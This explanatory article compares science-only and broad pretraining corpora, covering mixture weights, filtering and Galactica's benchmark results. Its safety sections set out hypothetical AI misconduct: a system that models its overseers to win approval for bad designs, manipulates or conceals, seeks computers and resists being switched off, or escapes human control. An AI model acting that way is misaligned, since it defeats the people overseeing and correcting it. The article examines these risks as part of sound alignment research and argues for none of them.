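# Science-only and broad pretraining data: what each does to a language model

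## What is a pretraining corpus, and how can it be restricted to science?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, called its pretraining corpus, which its developers choose. Most developers use a broad corpus, which includes general web pages, news, books, fiction, forums and social media as well as technical writing. A few have used a science-only corpus, made almost entirely of papers, textbooks, reference works, technical data and code. The choice affects what a model knows and how it writes, and perhaps the values its answers express.

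### From raw text to an assistant

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, based on the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the loss on that prediction slightly smaller. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Because the correct token is already in the text, nobody has to label the data, and training can run over trillions of tokens.

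Being able to do a derivation helps a model predict its last line, and knowing how people argue helps it predict the next reply in a forum argument. A corpus without forum threads gives the model no direct practice at such arguments.

This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, as in mathematics and code.

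Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and posttraining. The term is recent and has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and mixes more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, with general text. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the share of science, code and reasoning text rises during midtraining, while the size of each adjustment to the parameters falls quickly. In the Allen Institute for AI run described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion, less than 2% as many. A developer can therefore restrict one stage to science and leave the others broad, which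 is a much milder step than restricting all of training.

### Mixture weights and repeated passes

A domain is a group of documents that share a source, topic or format; *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) gives GitHub, books and Wikipedia as examples. Suppose a corpus has *k* domains. Developers give each domain *i* a mixture weight *h*<sub>i</sub>, which is its share of the training tokens. No weight is negative, and together they sum to one. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, define the training loss as the average loss over text sampled in these proportions, which comes to a weighted sum:

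$$L_h(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i \, L_i(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and *L*<sub>i</sub>(θ) is its average loss on domain *i*. Training favors improvements on domains with larger weights. In a corpus of 90% papers and 10% forum threads, reducing the loss on papers by 0.5 lowers the total by 0.45, while the same reduction on forum threads lowers it by only 0.05.

In a science-only corpus, every non-scientific domain has a weight of zero or close to it. If fiction has a weight of zero, the sum that makes up the training loss has no term for it, and nothing in training directly rewards predicting it well. The model can still improve at predicting fiction, because all domains share one set of parameters and much of what it learns from papers, such as English grammar, also lowers its loss on novels. Shukor and colleagues therefore separate the training loss from the loss on a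 target domain, which need not be one of the training domains. How much carries over from one to the other has to be measured, and the case for or against a science-only corpus depends heavily on the result.

Weights also determine repetition. If a run uses *T* tokens in total and a source holds *S*<sub>i</sub> tokens, the number of passes over that source is

$$\text{passes}_i = \frac{h_i \, T}{S_i}$$

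which is the rule that *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) applies when it copies a small, fact-rich dataset into a stream of web text. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient worked case, since *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists its sources. The model trained on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had a weight of 60% and held 410 billion tokens after filtering, so training covered 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44 of it. A collection of books with a weight of 8% and only 12 billion tokens went round about twice. (Not every published row obeys the formula. For WebText2, a set of pages gathered from links, it gives 3.5 passes where the paper prints 2.9.)

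There is less scientific text than text overall, so a science-only training run has to repeat its data more often than a broad run of the same length. Ettinger and colleagues, citing earlier work that found rapidly diminishing returns from repetition, avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times. The science corpus that Meta AI built in 2022 for its model Galactica held 106 billion tokens, and a run as long as Olmo 3's, at 5.9 trillion tokens, would have to go through it about 56 times. Ettinger and colleagues have since collected about 1.17 trillion tokens of academic PDFs, arXiv papers, code, mathematical web pages and encyclopedia text. The same run would need about five passes over these, which is within their limit, though not every academic PDF is about science. Scarcity is therefore a weaker objection to science-only pretraining than it was in 2022, at least for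 runs of this size.

### Four ways to shape a corpus

Developers can choose sources, filter documents, change mixture weights, or have a model write new text. Most combine several of these.

The most direct way to restrict a corpus to science is to list trusted sources and collect little else. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Galactica*. Papers made up 83.0% of their tokens, code 6.9%, reference material 6.5% and knowledge bases 2.0%. Filtered Common Crawl pages supplied another 1.0%, so the corpus was not strictly science-only. They called the approach normative because the builder starts from a clear idea of what should enter the corpus, whereas the usual practice is to collect web text and clean it afterwards. The resulting corpus was smaller than those of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which by their comparison held at least 300 billion tokens each.

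Filtering starts with a huge, miscellaneous collection of documents. A small model called a quality classifier scores each document by its similarity to chosen examples of good text, and the developer keeps those that score above a threshold. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained such classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half ordinary web text, and got their best results by keeping only the top 10% of pages. The choice of positive examples made a large difference to the model's general performance. On an average of 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the positive examples were instruction-style answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations, compared with 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles.

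"Quality" in this literature is thus a technical term. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) call a document high-quality or toxic when a classifier scores it that way, regardless of what a human reader would think. They also distinguish filters that keep a wanted kind of text from filters that only remove an unwanted kind. A developer who wants science from the web needs the first kind, and it doesn't have to judge quality. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics, including "Science and Technology", and a developer could keep that topic and discard most of the rest. Cruder rules work too. For Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, collected web pages that contained formulas in MathJax, a common format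 for displaying equations online.

Changing the weights alters how often training draws on each part of the collection, but not the collection itself. The usual form is upsampling, which gives a kind of text a larger share of training than it has in the collected data. GPT-3's developers upsampled the sources they judged to be better. Ettinger and colleagues chose their weights by experiment. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture weights, and searched for the best mixture that their limit on repetition allowed. Shukor and colleagues fitted formulas to small runs and used them to predict the loss of larger models trained on new mixtures, with an error of around 2% for arXiv papers and below 1% for general web text. However, they fitted the formulas only to mixtures that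 gave every domain a weight above 0.1, so the formulas are unreliable for a corpus with no general text at all.

These methods can interact in unexpected ways. Li and colleagues took several versions of Common Crawl and replaced a third of each with material from Wikipedia, books, arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. This helped when the web text was weakly filtered. The average score across 22 tests rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older dataset, but fell from 31.1 to 29.5 for their own strictly filtered web text. The value of adding a reputable source therefore depends on the text it replaces. Li and colleagues designed their tests mainly for language understanding, and they concede that their models do less well on code and mathematics, where technical sources would probably help most.

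Finally, developers can generate text, called synthetic data, instead of finding it. One model writes new documents, or rewrites existing ones in a cleaner or more instructive form, and another model trains on the result. *OctoThinker* lists the large-scale use of synthetic data among the purposes of midtraining. Synthetic data is attractive for a science-only corpus because a model can produce exercises and explanations where human authors wrote few. But it makes the restriction to science harder to define, because the model that writes the text has usually been trained on a broad corpus.

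### How widely past corpora differed

Longpre and colleagues compiled the make-up of 17 well-known models' training data. Their "web" category covers Common Crawl and other scrapes, "dialogue" covers forums, social media and conversations, and "academic" covers research papers, textbooks and mathematics. Seven of the models show the spread, in percent:

| Model (developer) | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Dialogue | Code | Academic |
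|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 82 | 16 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 4.5 | 82 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| PaLM (Google) | 4 | 28 | 13 | 50 | 5 | – |
| GPT-J/Neo (EleutherAI) | 1.5 | 38 | 15 | 4.5 | 13 | 28 |
| AlphaCode (DeepMind) | – | – | – | – | 100 | – |
| Galactica (Meta) | 1 | 7 | 1 | – | 7 | 84 |
| Minerva (Google) | <1 | 1.5 | <1 | 2.5 | <1 | 95 |

These figures describe data that developers collected up to some point between 2020 and 2022. Outsiders would struggle to compile the same table for the strongest models of 2026 because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed. The corpora in the table vary widely. Half of PaLM's corpus was dialogue, while GPT-3's had no text in that category and was 82% web text. The categories are also rough. The table lists Galactica's corpus as 7% web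 text, although Taylor and colleagues' breakdown assigns only 1% to Common Crawl.

Minerva's row is the most likely to mislead, because it describes only further training and so makes Minerva look like the purest science model in the table. Lewkowycz and colleagues started with finished PaLM models, which had already been trained on PaLM's half-conversational corpus, and continued training them on mostly technical text. Mathematical web pages made up 47.5% of the new data and arXiv papers another 47.5%, so half of the "academic" 95% came from the web. The other 5% was general text from PaLM's own data. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, was trained on 26 billion more tokens. If PaLM went through its corpus of at least 300 billion tokens just once, technical text made up less than 8% of this version's total training data. Minerva's results are therefore evidence about adding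 science to broad pretraining. Of the models in the table, only Galactica tests the effect of replacing broad data with papers and reference works.

### Four recurring tests

A single average score would hide much of the difference between corpora, since a model may do well on chemistry exams and badly on how to get a stain out of a shirt. Four tests recur in the literature. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, from chemistry to law. The leading models now score above 90%, so it separates smaller or older models better than the newest ones. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a short everyday story or set of instructions; people score 95.6%, and GPT-3 scored about 79%. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an ordinary physical job would work. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions,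 using questions that many people get wrong because of them.

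## Why would anyone train a model only on science and engineering?

A science-only corpus leaves out most of what people write, so anyone who proposes one needs a good reason. There are three main arguments for it. A limited training budget may achieve more when spent on technical text. A model that never learns how people think and behave may be less able to deceive or manipulate them. Scientific text may also contain fewer falsehoods and prejudices than the open web. A corpus could do well by one of these standards and badly by the others.

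### Getting more from a limited budget

Training on a token of celebrity gossip takes as much compute as training on a token of organic chemistry. Academic text and code together made up 7% of the tokens in LLaMA's corpus, so a one-trillion-token run in the same proportions would include about 70 billion tokens of technical material. A science-only run of the same length would include about fourteen times as much, and the 1.17 trillion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues gathered from such sources could supply it without repetition. A small model also has few parameters in which to store what it learns, so learning football results leaves less room for facts about enzymes.

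This calculation assumes that general text does nothing for technical skill, which is doubtful. Minerva, a mathematical model, was built on a language model whose training data was half conversation. The argument also weakens as budgets grow, because a large laboratory can pay to train on both technical and general text.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that all the world's scientific publications contain much less text than current language models are trained on. They argue that it takes far less information to describe how the world works than to answer questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, but using them to work out the properties of a molecule takes a lot of computation.

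A small science-only corpus may well contain the scientific theories, but an ordinary language model learns to use them by predicting text in which people use them, and a small corpus has less of that text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes learning the theories first and then generating practice data from them, much as AlphaGo trained on games generated from the rules of Go. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried the necessary algorithms at the scale of the largest models.

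### A model that knows little about people

The safety argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Most plans for making such a system safe involve teaching it what people want or approve of, or having it imitate how they think. Kumar and Garrabrant call anything learned in this way a human model, and they give several reasons to be wary of it.

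People who propose this mainly worry about how to check the system's work. Suppose a city asks an AGI to design its transit network. Engineers first test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and the supporting evidence is persuasive. If the system can model transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to optimize for the engineers' approval. If it can also model human judgement in detail, it may have found a design that pleases the engineers more than it serves passengers.

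Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Say that half of all candidate designs are good, and that engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones by mistake, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If the system has learned what engineers tend to overlook, and 60% of its bad designs are approved, the same approval means only a 60% chance that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more a system's outputs reflect knowledge of human judgement, the less independent a check human judgement provides on them.

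Avoiding human models doesn't fully remove the problem. Engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and rebuild the system will tend to keep versions whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can exploit that model every time it works on a problem.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programming error flips the sign of the objective, the system will pursue the opposite of what its designers intended, so it is better for that objective to concern puzzles than human welfare. A good psychological model of people also makes it easier to hack, conceal and manipulate, and they think a small design change could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them. More speculatively, they worry that a sufficiently detailed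 simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts goal-seeking people might come to contain goal-seeking parts, though they think the added risk from such parts is small.

### STEM AI on four criteria

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems. They would also inspect its internal computations with transparency tools to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger focused more on technical problems than on scientific literature, and his examples of progress were theorem proving and protein folding. A program can predict a protein's shape without being trained on any prose, so a language model trained on millions of papers is a much looser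 version of his plan.

He judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria, two about safety and two about whether anyone would use the result.

A training objective is outer aligned if we would like a model that was really trying to achieve it. Hubinger thinks STEM AI's objective probably isn't, because the best conceivable solver of technical problems would seek whatever helps solve them, such as more computers and protection from being switched off. This would put it at odds with people. He adds that STEM AI might still be safe overall if developers could stop such a solver from emerging in practice.

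That is a matter of inner alignment, which asks how training can guarantee that the resulting model pursues the objective. A standard example of failure, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* retells, is a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the program learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it. STEM AI is supposed to be safe because the model considers nothing outside its technical problems. Hubinger finds this insufficient, because such a model could still build other models that do. To strengthen the protection, he thinks developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or permit only myopic searches, which judge an output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences.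 He hopes that the absence of human models would help in both cases, since modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Hubinger wrote in 2020 that the answer would depend on how hard technical problems turned out to be for machine learning compared with fields such as language and robotics. Two years later, Google built Minerva on a general language model, which suggests that he separated technical problems from language too sharply. General language training may be part of the cheapest way to build a technical model.

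Performance competitiveness means whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points. A system confined to technical problems can't run a company or answer a customer. But he thinks solving protein folding or developing nanotechnology could cure major illnesses and be worth more than everything other kinds of AI might do.

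Hubinger's most serious complaint is that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that couldn't help with aligning later systems. Its safety comes from not modeling people, and alignment means fitting a system to people. STEM AI could therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without improving anyone's understanding of how to control it. Hubinger suggests using it for applications that might help, such as whole-brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain in software. He is unsure that this would work, and the task is an awkward fit for a system that is supposed to contain no knowledge of people.

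### Three objections to the safety argument

Scientific text contains information about people. A textbook's exercises and warnings show what examiners want and where students go wrong. Researchers write papers to persuade reviewers, and psychology, economics and much of medicine study people. Since training rewards a model for predicting what comes next, it also rewards the model for working out what sort of person is writing. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry information about the people who set them. They contrast a system that learns in a computer-generated virtual world, which they think is unlikely to develop models of humans, with one that learns from human text and video. Scientific papers are human text, so a model trained on them belongs in the second group.

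The best reply is that knowledge of people comes in degrees. Knowing that students confuse mass with weight takes far less understanding of people than knowing how to talk a tired engineer into sharing a password. A developer can also narrow the corpus further by dropping the social sciences, or by dropping all prose and keeping proofs and measurements. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes a similar idea, which is to choose a narrow system's field so that it has no expertise in skills that would help it escape human control, such as persuasion and hacking. But science-only corpora usually contain a good deal of code, so they may limit skill at persuasion while teaching hacking. Kumar and Garrabrant would also object to limiting knowledge of people only partly. They argue that designers should make human models very good if they are worth having, and avoid them entirely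 if they are dangerous.

Narrow training also doesn't guarantee narrow goals. A system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that this holds even when the goal has nothing to do with people. A theorem prover might have as much reason to acquire computers as a chatbot. Its ignorance of people would make it worse at persuading them to provide computers, but it could learn from its users, build a more capable successor, or cooperate with a system that has the skills it lacks.

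One reply is that goals are only part of the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs goals, intelligence and affordances (ways of acting on the world), and that removing any one of these is enough to prevent most ways of losing control. They don't regard a base model as goal-directed. It typically acquires goals through post-training, or through software that uses its predictions to choose actions. On this view, a narrow corpus limits a system's abilities, and the system might be safe to run if they stay limited enough. The restriction contains a system with bad goals without improving its goals, and it gets weaker as the system becomes better at learning things its corpus left out.

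The last objection is that much useful work requires some understanding of the person who wants it done. Written instructions nearly always omit something the writer cares about, such as that a cheap bridge must also be safe. Kumar and Garrabrant say it is hard to see how a machine could turn vague requests into correct specifications without a model of the people making them. Post-training makes it even harder to avoid modeling people, since it usually teaches a language model what they prefer. Avoiding human models may also mean giving up human supervision as a safeguard, because a system whose reasoning is supervised and corrected by people will learn about them.

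The best reply here is to leave the translation to people. A mathematician can state a conjecture in formal language and have a simple program check the proof. Neither proving nor checking it requires information about why people care about the result. This works where success has an exact definition, but not for the transit network, whose purpose is to suit its riders. The safety argument is therefore strongest for a specialised tool with checkable outputs and weakest for a general assistant trained only on journals. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems without human models, which they thought the field had neglected, but they did not claim to have settled the matter.

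### Is scientific text more truthful?

Papers usually go through review, cite their evidence and describe their methods, which forum posts seldom do. It seems reasonable to expect a model that reads only papers to repeat fewer falsehoods. To see how far this goes, consider what pretraining rewards. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the documents in which a certain phrase appears continue it with a false claim, and the rest continue it with the true one. If the model gives the false claim probability *p*, its average loss at that point is

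$$-f \log p - (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *f*. If the model has no other clue to tell the documents apart, then, the best thing it can do is repeat the falsehood as often as its corpus does. Choosing better sources lowers *f*, and that is a real benefit. But nothing in the formula depends on which claim is true. Where a whole field has been wrong, *f* is close to one, and a model trained on that field's papers will repeat the error with confidence.

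Old journals contain many abandoned theories, and some present the prejudices of their day as findings. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that scientists also bring their own politics, loyalties and biases to their work, and gives the example of Robert Oppenheimer, reputedly a skilled manipulator. LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. It takes experiments to find out how much prejudice a model picks up from such text, and Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica for stereotypes. Even an accurate paper can be unsafe, because it can contain hazardous knowledge.

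Asking a model for true statements only does not help much either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that people who have promised to tell the truth still lie and make mistakes, so a model that imitates human text well will follow such a promise with some falsehoods. We want to know whether a claim is true, but a model that imitates text estimates whether someone would write it.

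### Keeping the text and recording who wrote it

This distinction is the basis of Scientist AI, the alternative that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and LawZero is now developing. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, they are suspicious of imitation. They argue that a model that learns to continue human writing will also pick up human goals, including self-preservation, and a readiness to deceive. But they would keep the writing and change what the model learns from it. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says the process takes the data behind current frontier models, "not just scientific data, but all data", and rewrites it as true statements. For example, the false statement "the Earth is flat" can be rewritten as "a member of the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true.

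*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) details a rewriting procedure called contextualization, which sorts every record into one of two classes. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something, with the place and date. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" aren't claims about the world, but they can be recorded as communication acts because somebody said them.

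Whenever a source claims X, the system has to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable. A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable such statements are, given all the data. Users can ask it whether X is true, which is a different question from whether somebody would say X.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the source matters. Suppose X is initially as likely to be true as false. A careful laboratory would assert X with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so its assertion raises the probability of X to 0.9. A forum whose members love the idea would assert X with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if false, so its assertion raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. The forum post can stay in the corpus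 because it barely changes the probability the system assigns to X, and it remains useful evidence about the forum.

Bengio and colleagues treat even published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system can weigh rival theories against the measurements and doesn't have to accept the current consensus. In this respect their proposal is stricter about scientific text than a science-only corpus, which simply includes it.

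The proposal also gives up the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. The Predictor is meant to model people well, including how they scheme and deceive, and it needs that knowledge for one of its main tasks. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much more likely a specified harm would be if the system answered than if it didn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the recipe's chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30%, so the system withholds the answer. A model without knowledge of people could hardly estimate that chance of harm.

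Safety has to come from elsewhere, then, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) locates the heart of the case in the training process. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world as a result of its answers, a condition called consequence invariance. From this and other assumptions Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause harm above a set threshold even with the check on its answers in place:

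$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To define *R*<sub>shell</sub>, they imagine sorting randomly initialised Predictors by training loss and finding the level at which dangerous ones are most common. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the fraction that are dangerous at that level, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training could increase such a fraction. If the fraction were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training pushes towards them. But they haven't measured either quantity, so the inequality is only as reassuring as those arguments. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

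Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization of text must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it, and their examples suggest that writing one will be hard. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero does the same with the claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. Yet both are conclusions that people drew from many measurements, and published theories are supposed to count as communication acts. Somebody has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to enter as facts. The curator of a science-only corpus faces much the same decision, though it comes up less often with Scientist AI.

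Another difficulty is that nearly all text outside mathematics and the measured sciences consists of communication acts, so the system will rarely see an observed fact about, say, politics or friendship. Its estimates of truth on such subjects may therefore mean nothing. Bengio and colleagues answer that the compulsory "X is true" explanation gives the system practice in every subject, and that a single underlying fact will often explain the statements of many sources more simply than a separate explanation for each. They describe this as an assumption that still has to be tested, and LawZero has proposed experiments to do so.

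Cost is also an obstacle. For the full design, LawZero would have to train its Predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany has promised 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

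## What happened when models were trained almost entirely on science?

Galactica, which Meta AI released in November 2022, is the best-documented attempt to build a large language model from scientific text. Its developers hoped that scientists would one day ask such a model questions instead of using a search engine, and that it would find connections between papers that no one person has time to read. They published detailed tests of its knowledge and behavior, but they also changed several things besides the training data, so the effects of the data are hard to isolate.

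### What went into the corpus

Taylor and colleagues gathered 106 billion tokens to train Galactica, 83% of them from papers. Meta advertised 48 million papers, but the corpus held only the abstracts of about 40 million of them. Those abstracts made up a tenth of the papers' tokens, so Galactica was trained mostly on the full texts of some 8 million papers. A third of the whole corpus came from arXiv.

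The developers also excluded nine entire fields from the papers they took from Semantic Scholar, a large index, because they doubted the quality of the text. These were psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. They also removed journals whose papers drew few citations. Most of the excluded fields study people, so the filter somewhat resembles one that Kumar and Garrabrant might have asked for, although nobody designed it for safety. Some text about people remained, though, because the developers kept medicine and added 5 billion tokens from Wikipedia, which includes biographies, accounts of wars and film plots. Wikipedia made up nearly 5% of the corpus, well above the 1% in Longpre and colleagues' table.

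To train for long enough, the developers had to repeat the corpus of 106 billion tokens. They trained on 450 billion tokens in total, or about 4.25 passes. Earlier research suggested that repetition does harm, yet the loss on text held out from training kept falling for four passes in models of every size. At the start of the fifth pass, the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, began to overfit, improving on the training text while getting worse on new text, so the developers stopped training. They suspected that careful selection of the data, or something in the nature of scientific data, had made repetition less harmful, but they tested neither explanation. For proteins unlike any in the training data, overfitting began a pass earlier.

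### Markers for citations, working and molecules

The developers added special tokens to mark some of the structure of science that ordinary text doesn't show. They replaced each citation with the title and lead author of the cited paper, between an opening and a closing marker. When a user types the opening marker after a sentence, the model predicts which paper to cite there. Other markers enclose proteins, written as strings of amino-acid letters, and molecules in a notation called SMILES, in which glycine is C(C(=O)O)N. The software splits these strings into single characters and splits numbers into single digits.

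Another pair of markers encloses step-by-step working. People do the small steps of a calculation in their heads and write down only the main ones, so a model trained on written text sees arguments with missing steps. The developers assembled about 21,500 worked problems with more of the steps filled in. One of their examples is to find how much force, beyond its own weight, it takes to lift a 35 mm needle off the surface of water. Galactica's answer starts from the surface tension, 0.0728 newtons per metre, rearranges the formula to give *F* = 0.0728 × (2 × 0.035), and then uses a short program for the multiplication, which comes to 0.0051 newtons. A computer can run such programs, but the developers left this feature off in their tests, so the model had to do its own arithmetic.

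### Equations, mathematics and exams

All the models in these comparisons are far behind current ones. What matters is how Galactica compared with general models of its own time.

In one test, Taylor and colleagues asked models to write 434 well-known equations from their names, then checked the answers by hand. The largest Galactica got 68.2% right, the latest version of GPT-3 got 49.0%, and OPT, Meta's general model with 175 billion parameters, got 8.9%. Galactica's lead over GPT-3 was about 30 points in physics and under 5 in economics, one of the fields that the developers had filtered out of Semantic Scholar. One would expect this pattern if the corpus made the difference. However, the developers had used this test and others like it while building the corpus, to find gaps in the model's knowledge and decide what to change, so the score partly reflects how well they had prepared for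 this test.

The gap was most striking on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Galactica scored 20.4% and PaLM 8.8%, even though PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was 4.5 times as large. A Galactica model with only 30 billion parameters also beat PaLM, scoring 12.7%. But Minerva, which is PaLM after further training on technical text, scored 33.6%. Because Minerva was also much larger than Galactica, its higher score doesn't show whether it is better to start with broad text or with science.

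On the mathematical parts of MMLU, Galactica scored 41.3% and Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind, scored 35.7%. Galactica's lead depended on the markers for working. Without them it scored 35.8%, almost exactly the same as Chinchilla. That is still a respectable result for the corpus, because Galactica was cheaper to train. A rough measure of training compute is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens:

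$$\frac{\text{Galactica}}{\text{Chinchilla}} \approx \frac{120 \times 450}{70 \times 1400} \approx 0.55$$

Galactica equalled Chinchilla at mathematics with a little over half the compute, but it did less well in other sciences. Chinchilla beat it on 12 of the 19 science and mathematics subjects on which Taylor and colleagues compare the two, including college biology (79.9% to 68.8%) and high-school statistics (58.8% to 41.2%). Galactica's best subjects tended to be advanced and mathematical ones, such as college mathematics, where it led by 43.0% to 32.0%. The developers explain that research papers contain little school-level science. The textbooks, encyclopedias and web pages that do explain basic concepts, such as the median, made up only a few billion tokens of the training data. The test format may also have lowered Galactica's scores, since Chinchilla was given five example questions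 before each test and Galactica was given none.

Galactica also set records on two sets of medical questions, scoring 77.6% on PubMedQA and 52.9% on MedMCQA. These scores are weaker evidence about the effect of the corpus, because the developers had included the practice questions from both sets in it.

### Good results on general tasks, and a rival explanation

Taylor and colleagues expected Galactica to give up some general ability in exchange for science. They tested it on 57 tasks, most of them unrelated to science, from BIG-bench, a collection of language tests from many researchers. Galactica averaged 48.7%, compared with 43.4% for OPT and 42.6% for BLOOM, an openly developed multilingual model about the same size as OPT. If every task counts equally, Galactica's lead over OPT shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.7. Galactica did much better than OPT on physics questions (65.5% vs. 42.8%) and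 on working out what a speaker is implying (69.9% vs. 49.6%). It did worse at recommending films (36.8% vs. 52.6%) and at riddles (42.9% vs. 57.1%).

The developers credit the quality of their corpus, but the task examples they mixed into pretraining could also be responsible, and they concede that they haven't separated the two effects. To make these examples, they took the training questions from dozens of existing tests and turned them into text with the answers attached. The examples came to 358 million tokens, of which about 275 million concern the properties of chemicals. The rest include reading-comprehension exercises, yes-or-no questions, 9,644 questions about everyday common sense and 18,246 examples of conversation, so the model's training wasn't purely scientific.

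That is only 0.3% of the corpus, but a small amount of this kind of training can improve a model a lot. Taylor and colleagues cite UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had trained further on question-and-answer sets. It outscored GPT-3 on MMLU, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger.

OPT and BLOOM were plain base models, and their scores suggest that they needed practice with the question format. Both scored 0.0% on MMLU's jurisprudence questions, and OPT scored 6.7% on European history. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. With scores that far below chance, the models almost certainly failed to answer in the required form, whatever they knew about law or history. Galactica scored 53.7% and 67.3% on the same two subjects, although its developers tried to keep law and history journals out of the corpus. It is unlikely to have learned more European history from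 physics papers than OPT learned from the web. Chinchilla, a general model that could handle the format, scored 79.6% and 78.8%.

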